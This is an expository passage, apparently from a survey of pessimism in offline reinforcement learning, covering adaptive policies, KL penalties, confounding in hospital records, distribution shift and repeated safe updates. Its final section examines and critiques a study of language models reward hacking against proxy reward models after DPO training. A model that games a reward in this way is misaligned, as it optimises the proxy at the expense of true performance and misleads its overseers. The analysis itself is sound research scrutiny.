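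Adapting helps only if the learner has enough decisions to make and sees the results in time to use them. With two decisions, always choosing C guarantees 1.2, while trying A first guarantees 1. With three, trying A first has the better guarantee, 2 compared with 1.8. If the learner sees no payments until all ten decisions are over, it cannot adapt, and C is again the best choice. This could easily happen in a hospital that measures survival after a year.

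Irreversible harm can make the worst-case criterion select C even when adaptive policies are allowed. If a wrong first choice reduces the total reward by an extra H but leaves later rewards intact, trying A guarantees 9 − H, which is better than 6 only when H is below 3. If a wrong choice removes all later rewards, trying A guarantees nothing, so the criterion selects C. A may still be better on average, since someone who thinks World 1 has a probability above 60% expects more than 6 from choosing it.

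Irreversible harm makes learning by trial and error dangerous, but there may be safer ways to learn. If a laboratory test uses one decision, yields no reward and safely reveals which world is the real one, testing first guarantees 9 in the harsher version too.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) make a related argument for offline learning in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. In one example, a robot has to leave a room with four doors, and a picture shows which one is unlocked. If it misreads the picture, a fixed policy keeps trying the same locked door, but an adaptive policy tries another. In a second example, a driver's records mostly cover main roads, but a little-used side street may be faster. A pessimistic policy stays on the main roads, while an adaptive one can try the side street and turn back if it is blocked.

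"Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to be Adaptive" uses a Bayesian objective, the average return over all environments that could have produced the data. It proves that the best policy for this objective generally depends on what the agent has observed since deployment, and that in some problems the best policy without memory does far worse. Its algorithm trains an ensemble of value functions and weights them equally at first. As the policy acts, the algorithm lowers the weight of the value functions whose predictions turn out wrong.

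In the experiments, the benefit of adapting depended on whether the data supported several distinct hypotheses. With pictures of everyday objects on the doors, the adaptive policy often escaped even when only one value function in the ensemble identified the picture correctly. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a conservative policy, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. The gains were small on the D4RL robot tasks, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest this is because those datasets rarely support several clearly different hypotheses.

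### Removing the penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a later paper by Ni and colleagues, takes the Bayesian approach much further. It starts with a two-armed bandit whose data cover only one arm, which gives a reward half the time. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses that arm. The Bayesian learner briefly tries the other arm and then settles on whichever seems better. Over 100 decisions, it gets slightly less reward than the pessimistic learner when the other arm is worse and much more when that arm is clearly better.

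In larger problems, removing the penalty brings back the overestimation it was meant to prevent. The NEUBAY algorithm addresses this by simulating long runs in a learned model. It adds up the predicted rewards along a run, then adds an estimate of all later rewards, which is the source of most of the overestimation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 8% after 256.

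Long imagined runs are useful only if the model stays accurate. NEUBAY trains 100 models, uses one of them for each run, and stops the run if the models disagree about a state-action pair more than they do anywhere in the data. So the algorithm is still somewhat cautious about uncertainty, even though it subtracts nothing from the reward. Lowering the threshold from the maximum disagreement in the data to the 90th percentile, which stops runs earlier, reduced the average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, mostly because of severe overestimation.

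Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with leading conservative algorithms on 33 datasets:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(For the last two benchmarks, the comparison is with the best algorithm that also learns a model of the environment.)

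NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, five of the seven with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, and only three of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. This roughly fits the bandit example, in which trying something new helps when the recorded behaviour is poor.

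One of NEUBAY's clearest losses was on data from a medium-quality policy for the hopper robot, where it scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score to 105.8, so the lack of a penalty explains most of that loss. In AntMaze, however, every penalty tested made the results much worse. More pessimism does not always help with narrow data, because a penalty can also stop a robot from ever reaching a distant goal.

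A small penalty made almost no difference to the average score across the D4RL locomotion datasets, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. The best penalty strength varied by dataset. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common practice for such benchmarks.

The scores are also weaker evidence for the value of adaptation than the bandit example might suggest. A version of NEUBAY without memory scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, and on NeoRL it scored slightly higher than the full version, 66.8 against 64.7. Memory was essential in AntMaze, but elsewhere much of the performance came from planning without a penalty. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues recommend that developers consider restoring the penalty.

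### A large penalty in the right shape

The effect of pessimism depends on more than its amount. In a bandit, subtracting the same amount from every arm's estimated value never changes which arm is chosen. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) shows that something similar holds when a policy has to work in situations that did not occur in training.

Their test problem is a robot arm that has to reach the centre of a circle with its hand. Its shoulder can sit anywhere on the circle. The network trains with the shoulder in four positions, a quarter-turn apart, and the test uses other positions. Because the task looks the same from every position after a rotation, the true value of an action does not depend on where the shoulder is. They trained networks on values that were deliberately too low. In the symmetric version, the underestimates were the same after a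 quarter-turn. In the asymmetric version, they differed. The table shows the average return in the test positions, where the best possible is about 1:

| Largest underestimate | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Symmetric underestimates did no harm even at ten times the maximum return, while asymmetric ones led to a worse policy at only a tenth of the maximum return. In the last row, the asymmetric network also did badly in the training positions, with a return of 0.51, so a failure to generalise doesn't fully explain the 0.23. The row above is a cleaner comparison, because both networks were perfect in training and differed only in the test.

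Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, with an infinitely wide network, symmetric pessimism of any size can generalise perfectly, provided the best action's value stays far enough above the others. They also prove that in some problems a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric value function must fail where a far more pessimistic symmetric one succeeds.

In offline learning, the data determine where the penalty is large. Suppose a hospital has many records of a drug from one ward and few from another. A count-based penalty will discourage the drug in the second ward, even if patients respond identically in both. If the analyst knows that the ward makes no difference, the learner can pool the records or require the same decision in both wards.

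For the robot arm, the researchers tried this with implicit Q-learning and data from one shoulder position. Without adjustment, the policy's test return was 0.49 with expert data and 0.32 with poor data. Adding rotated copies of the data raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.61. Directly penalising the policy for acting differently after a rotation gave 0.98 and 0.85. But someone has to know the symmetry in advance, and the evidence comes from one simulated task. If patients in the two wards do respond differently, forcing the decisions to match would introduce an error.

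### References that are too sure of themselves

A KL penalty can be too restrictive for another reason, which is that the reference policy may be confident about situations it has never seen. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in robot control, where an action is a set of continuous numbers and a policy gives a normal distribution over them. For a single number, let the new policy have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference μ₀ and σ₀. The divergence is

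KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the new policy and the reference are Gaussian, with standard deviations σ and σ₀. If σ is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.5, the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is 1.6 nats when σ₀ is 0.5, 12.5 nats when it is 0.1, and about 1,300 nats when it is 0.01. The pull towards the reference grows like 1/σ₀², so a narrow reference can overwhelm the reward and make training unstable.

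A reference policy should predict a narrow spread of actions near the expert demonstrations and a wide one elsewhere. But when neural networks were trained to imitate experts, their predicted spread was small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero away from them. The penalty was therefore strongest where the demonstrations gave no information about what an expert would do.

Rudner and colleagues tested this on a simulated hand that has to open a door, with 25 demonstrations. All the references had the same average actions and differed only in their spread. Taking the average actions opened the door about 80% of the time. Policies trained with spreads from neural-network methods, including ensembles, succeeded at most 20% of the time. Those trained with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, succeeded close to 100% of the time.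 The reference's spread has to grow in unfamiliar states, and setting a minimum spread did not solve the problem, since the neural-network references already had one.

These experiments involved continuous actions and further training in the environment, so the numbers do not apply to language models. In language models, the penalty grows much more gently as a response becomes rarer under the reference policy, but it can still keep a good response rare. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the good one a probability of one in a trillion. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the penalty produces the good response only about 0.05% of the time.

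### When the data contain nothing better

If the records cover only the baseline policy, a pessimistic learner will keep it. That may be the right decision today, but if nobody tries the alternatives, next year's records still won't show whether any of them is better.

If offline training gives an action almost no probability, later training may hardly ever try it, even if it is good. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this an opportunity cost of conservatism. They argue that when a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should preserve its ability to explore and correct itself. They acknowledge the opposing view that conservatism should come first, especially when the stakes are high, and accept that some conservatism may still be necessary. There is little theory yet about when a policy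 trained this way can safely discover good actions missing from the data.

A hospital can limit the harm from exploration by exploring rarely. In the first example, treatment A saved 60% of patients and treatment B had only nine records. Suppose the hospital gives B to a random 2% of its next 10,000 patients. Even if B saves none of them, average survival falls by only 1.2 percentage points, which is the slack the hospital has to accept. The trial adds about 200 records for B and shrinks the half-width of its confidence interval from 45 points to about nine. But the slack is averaged over all 10,000 patients, and in the worst case about 120 people who would have survived with A die. Such a trial is therefore acceptable only if there is already good reason to think that B is not much worse.

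When a single mistake could be catastrophic, the learner can instead ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that can ask a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent starts with a large class of possible models of the world, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities from what it observes. The models need not be MDPs, so the agent can consider that the world may change or that an event long ago still matters.

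At each step, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over the models it has kept.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
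4. If the mentor would earn more than the agent's worst-case return plus a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case return is zero. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

Unlike the pessimistic imitator, this agent is cautious about what the world will do, so it can act differently from its mentor and outperform it. For instance, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

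Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. If E does happen, the mentor chose the action that caused it. Here w(μ) is the starting probability of the true model μ, and c_E is smaller for events that are harder to describe.

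The proof adds a model to the class. This model matches the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E whatever the agent observes. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the added model in its set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case return of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or asks the mentor. The argument against staying close to an imitator used a similar extra model, but in that case the added model allowed dangerous behaviour.

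Nobody has to list the disasters in advance, or even be able to recognise them, but the agent must be extremely cautious. If c_E is one in a million and w(μ) is 1%, the agent must ignore less than one part in two billion of its total probability to keep the chance of failure below 5%. A long initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could relax this requirement by raising the probability of the true model.

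The theorem makes several other assumptions. The agent's class of models must contain both the true world and the extra model for E. For the long-run results, its class of mentor models must also contain the real mentor. True rewards must always stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent does not repeatedly face a worst-case return of zero. There is no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how often it asks along the way. No practical algorithm can run such an agent with a large class of models. Cohen and Hutter point out that no general bound on regret is possible in a world with irreversible mistakes.

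The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. The first use of a better treatment is also unprecedented, so an agent cautious enough to avoid every new disaster of a given complexity will also avoid equally simple new benefits until the mentor tries them. How much the agent can improve therefore depends on what the mentor is willing to show it. In the version of the two-world example with irreversible harm, a mentor who knows that A is right can choose it once. From the payment of 1, the agent learns which world it is in and can then safely collect the full 10. If the mentor always chooses C, the agent learns nothing about A or B and can still guarantee no more than 6.

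## Which failures does pessimism miss?

Pessimism can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting a harmful policy. A lower confidence bound accounts only for random variation in the records. The policy's true value can lie below the bound if the records leave out an important cause, the reward measures the wrong thing, or the world changes. In these cases, adding more records narrows the interval without correcting the error.

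### Causes missing from the records

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, but the records do not show severity.

| | Share of severe cases | Survival in the records | Survival if all patients got this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
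| Untreated | 10% | 85% | 65% |

With 10,000 records for each option, the intervals have a half-width of about 1.5 points. The lower bound for "never treat" is 83.5%, far above the 65% upper bound for "always treat", so a pessimistic learner stops all treatment. Survival then falls from 74.25% under the doctors to 65%. The cause is confounding, which means that severity affects both the treatment and the outcome. Coverage is adequate because each option accounts for half of the records, and the bound is correct for the patients whom doctors chose not to treat, but those patients are mostly mild cases.

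Copying the doctors doesn't fully solve the problem either. A policy without access to severity data can only copy how often they treat, so it treats a random half of the patients. Survival is then 71.25%, three percentage points below the doctors' result.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this bias in records of 21,189 intensive-care stays. When their algorithm grouped sicker and healthier patients into the same state, it favoured too little treatment, because the healthier patients had received less and survived more often. They reduced the bias by redefining the states so that patients within each were more alike. They also estimated uncertainty by relearning the values on 100 resampled datasets, and the algorithm rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' actions with 99% confidence. Some of those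 rejections may be right, but the confidence level can't establish that because, as Liu and colleagues point out, resampling does not detect bias in the original data. Zhang and colleagues likewise say of their steroid-dosing policy that conservative Q-learning reduces the overestimation of rare actions but can't remove confounding.

### Assuming the worst about a hidden cause

A learner can also allow for hidden causes in its worst case. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard assumption that, among patients with the same recorded description, knowing the hidden cause changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. No hidden condition can then be more than Γ times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, or the reverse. In the example, severe illness is nine times as common among the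 treated, so Γ must be at least 9 for the assumption to hold.

A smaller Γ would also prevent the mistake. Of the treated patients, 36.5% died, so stopping treatment is an improvement only if fewer of them would have died without it. The death rate among untreated patients was 15%, and the treated patients' death rate without treatment could be up to Γ times as high. Once Γ exceeds 36.5/15, or about 2.4, stopping treatment is no longer an improvement in the worst case. At Γ = 9, neither is treating everyone, although it would actually raise survival to 77.5%, so the hospital leaves the decision to its doctors.

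In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) assume a limit on confounding and choose a policy by its worst-case gain over a baseline within that limit. They prove that if the true confounding is within the limit, the policy does no worse than the baseline, up to a sampling error that vanishes with more data. They tested the method on hormone therapy after the menopause. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the hormone arm of a parallel randomised trial early because heart disease had increased. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that women who chose the therapy also tended to live more healthily.

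Kallus and Zhou learned policies from data on 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome combined blood pressure with an assumed benefit for symptoms, whose size they varied. When the benefit was moderate, ordinary methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better at some values of Γ. When the therapy was bad for almost everyone, the robust method avoided harm but offered no improvement. When it was good for almost everyone, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than an ordinary method.

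Γ, like the radius of an ambiguity set, has to come from outside the data. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out most variables other than age changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. This gives a rough scale for Γ, but a hidden cause can be stronger than any recorded one. If the hospital in the example chose Γ = 1.2 based on this range, it would still stop treating its patients.

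*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that sets no limit on the hidden cause's influence. For patients who didn't get a given action in the records, the method assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next state. In the hospital, this gives a lower bound on survival of 0.5 × 85% = 42.5% for "never treat" and 31.75% for "always treat". Both bounds are valid, but "never treat", the harmful policy, still has the higher one. The hospital avoids choosing it only if it also compares the bounds with the doctors' known survival rate of 74.25%.

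In the group's experiments on twelve Atari games, the method beat a standard deep Q-network in every game where the demonstrator could see something the learner couldn't. In table tennis, for instance, the demonstrator played shots to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. The learner couldn't see the opponent, so it overestimated how good those shots were.

### Using traces of the hidden cause

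Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, try to correct for the hidden cause itself by using measurements that it affects. Suppose each patient has two blood readings from before the treatment decision. Each reading is high in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and their errors are unrelated. The records of untreated patients then show:

| First reading | Share with a high second reading | Survival |
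|---|---|---|
| High | 38.5% | 74.6% |
| Low | 21.6% | 88.6% |

The learner solves for two scores, one for patients with a high second reading and one for those with a low one, whose average in each row equals that row's survival rate. The scores are 0.233 for high and 1.067 for low. They average 0.40 among severe cases and 0.90 among mild ones, so they give the correct survival rate for any mix of the two. Half of all patients have a high second reading, so the average over everyone is 0.65, the true survival rate without treatment. The same calculation gives 0.775 for treated patients, so the learner now ranks the options correctly without observing severity.

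Lu and colleagues call such a set of scores a bridge function. When there are several decisions, they work backwards from the last one, much as in a Bellman backup. With limited data, many bridge functions fit about equally well, so the learner applies version-space pessimism to them, as it would to value functions. The learned policy's loss relative to the best policy shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories.

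This guarantee depends on several assumptions. Given the severity and the treatment, the first reading must carry no information about survival or the second reading. Given the severity, the second reading must carry no information about the doctors' choice. That assumption fails if doctors base treatment on that reading, as they often do, and it can't be checked from the records because they don't contain severity. The readings must also distinguish the hidden conditions well. If they were high in 52% of severe cases and 48% of mild ones, the two scores would differ by 12.5 instead of 0.83, and small sampling errors would become very large. The data must cover the best policy in the hidden states too, and the learner's function classes must be rich enough.

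*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) extends this approach to datasets from several settings, each of which may be insufficient alone. The method first uses causal assumptions to work out how the data determine a policy's value in the new setting. Pessimism then accounts for the remaining sampling error, but it can't correct a false causal assumption.

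### Harm that the baseline already does

Staying close to the data can also preserve harmful behaviour. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, studied a model that imitated clinicians' doses of fluids and vasopressors. They raised lactate, a sign of worsening shock, in patients' records and held the other measurements fixed. Guidelines call for more treatment then, but the model reduced its doses by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels. A second model, which did not see past doses and used conservative Q-learning, increased its doses by about 10%. The first model still scored better on both standard measures, with a much smaller error in predicting clinicians' doses and a slightly higher estimated return.

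Ren and Liao think the imitator had learned from the records of dying patients. Doctors may withdraw treatment when such a patient moves to comfort care, and the records do not label these cases. Withdrawal can be right for those patients but disastrous for someone who might recover. The explanation is plausible, but the missing labels prevent a direct test. The two models also differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

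An algorithm can also preserve a harmful action because it is rare. Suppose doctors accidentally gave an overdose in eight of 10,000 records for some state, and all eight patients died. With a threshold of 20 records, the standard version of SPIBB must keep giving the overdose at the same rate, 0.08%, while the relaxed version can drop it.

With a KL penalty, the harm persists for a different reason. If a reference model leaks private data in 1% of its responses and the reward ignores leaks, the penalised optimum leaks about as often. The penalty barely discourages removing the leaks, since doing so adds only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, of KL divergence, but the reward provides no incentive to remove them.

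A wrong reward can make a policy worse than its reference even if the data cover every option well. Suppose a hospital rewards stable blood pressure after one day. Drug A achieves it in 80% of patients and drug B in 70%, but survival is 70% with A and 75% with B. With 10,000 records for each drug, a pessimistic learner chooses A. If the reference uses the drugs equally often, a policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 still chooses A 88% of the time. The error doesn't depend on heavy-tailed rewards, and an ensemble trained on the same blood-pressure measurements would share it.

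### Averages that hide losses

Even when the reward is correct, the usual guarantee covers only the average return. Suppose the baseline always earns 100, and a new policy earns 102 in 99.9% of cases and −1,000 in the rest. The new policy's average is about 100.9, so it counts as a safe improvement even if the guarantee allows no drop below the baseline's average.

Risk-sensitive objectives give more weight to bad outcomes. A common one, conditional value at risk, averages the return over only the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. For the new policy, the worst 1% consists of the 0.1% of cases that are disasters and 0.9% that are ordinary, with an average return of −8.2. The baseline's average is still 100, so the new policy fails the comparison. This objective is also the worst-case average return over an ambiguity set in which an adversary may make any outcome up to 100 times as likely.

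The learner still needs information about the disaster. Even 1,000 records of the new policy's actions may well include no disaster, and the estimate for the worst 1% is then 102. It takes about 3,000 records without a disaster to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Comparing the worst 1% also can't distinguish the policies if survival is the only outcome measured and at least 1% of patients die under both.

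Conditional value at risk also does not guarantee that every group benefits. In the earlier example, where a new policy helped mild cases and harmed severe ones, a hospital would have to require separately that neither group be made worse off. That takes enough records for each group, and the records must show who belongs to it. Ren and Liao suspect that copying decisions to withdraw treatment would affect some groups more than others, because end-of-life decisions vary with race and social position, but they did not test this.

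### A world that changes or reacts

A confidence interval from old data describes the conditions under which the data were collected. Suppose a hospital's 10,000 records show a failure rate of 10%, with a half-width of 1.4 points. The true rate then doubles to 20%, and the hospital adds 1,000 new records to the old ones. The pooled estimate is 10.9%, and the interval narrows slightly, to between 9.6% and 12.2%, even though the true rate is now far outside it.

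Hospitals can change enough over time to make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis prediction model, trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008–2010, on admissions from 2017–2019. At a risk threshold of 10%, the shift led to one more missed case among 11 patients with sepsis and seven more false alarms among 89 without it. The model only made predictions, but a treatment policy that relied on them would have inherited the errors.

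Discarding old records does not always help, because a shift can reverse. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a hospital where planned operations fell and surgical patients became sicker during the first wave, but both measures had almost returned to their earlier levels after the second. A hospital can instead monitor incoming data for changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found such changes when one hospital altered how often it ordered certain blood tests. This monitoring works before outcomes are known, but it can miss a new pathogen that makes patients with the same test results more likely to die.

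A policy can also cause the distribution shift. Suppose a bank checked ten million small transfers and found that 0.1% were fraudulent. The confidence interval's half-width is only 0.04 percentage points, so the bank stops checking. Criminals notice and switch to small transfers. The old records were accurate, but the fraud rate depended on the checks. More data from when the bank checked transfers would not show how criminals behave without checks. The bank could learn this by removing the checks from a small random share of transfers, though criminals may not react until the change is large enough to notice.

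### A hundred safe updates

A guarantee for one update weakens when an organisation repeats the procedure. If each update can fail with probability up to δ = 0.05, the organisation can expect up to five failures in 100 updates. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Actual failure rates can be much lower than δ, as in the Mountain Car experiments of Thomas and colleagues. At a rate of 0.6% per update, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent updates is still 45%.

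To keep the total risk below 5%, the organisation can set δ to 0.0005 for each update. With Hoeffding's inequality, each update then needs about 2.25 times as many records for the same half-width. Slack also adds up, so if each policy may fall one point below its predecessor, the hundredth may be 100 points below the original. Comparing every new policy with the original baseline prevents this.

A policy can also drift far from the original through small updates if each is penalised only for its divergence from the previous policy. Suppose each update raises the odds of a one-in-a-million event by 15%. This change adds at most 0.0025 nats of KL divergence per update, but after 100 updates the event has a probability of 54%, and the divergence from the original policy is about 6.8 nats. The penalty would stay small throughout, so designers also need to measure the distance from a fixed reference.

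Regulators of medical software face the same problem. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* notes that a system that keeps learning may develop new risks after approval, while locking it gives up possible benefits. China's regulator compares an update based on new training data with the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The manufacturer must submit the update for review if performance differs by a statistically significant amount. Minor updates need no new registration, so small declines accumulate in this comparison, and the manufacturer must submit the next update once they add up to a significant difference. But a small test can miss a real decline. With 500 test patients for each version, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% would usually not be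 significant.

### Does caution offline lead to more reward hacking later?

Language models often go through two such updates, first offline on human preferences and then online against a reward model. One might expect a more cautious first stage to make the second one safer. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its reference. They then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models and measured its true performance by its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of reward hacking rose with β:

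| β | Reward hacking | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

With only three settings of β, the results would come out in increasing order one time in six even if β had no effect. Sahoo and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05, but the rank order of three points can't support that, and they do not report repeated runs.

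The measure is a bigger problem. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up only the positive differences over the course of training. But the difference was mostly negative, which means that accuracy had done better than the proxy relative to their starting values. At the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. Accuracy probably started at zero in that run, so the formula divided later values by a tiny constant. If so, the run scored well on the measure for a reason unrelated to caution.

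The proposed mechanism does not fit the results well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes a model's responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. They state in their proposition that entropy, a measure of variety, can't rise with β, but conclude in their proof that it can't fall. After offline training, entropy was between about 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions, and during online training it rose slightly in the most cautious one. That version's responses were also closer to the reward models' training data. Only the growing disagreement between the reward models fits the argument.

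Even a reliable difference between the runs would be hard to attribute to offline training, because β also set the strength of the penalty during the online stage. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis. A proper test would keep the online penalty the same for every version, try more values of β with several runs of each, and report the proxy reward and the accuracy separately.
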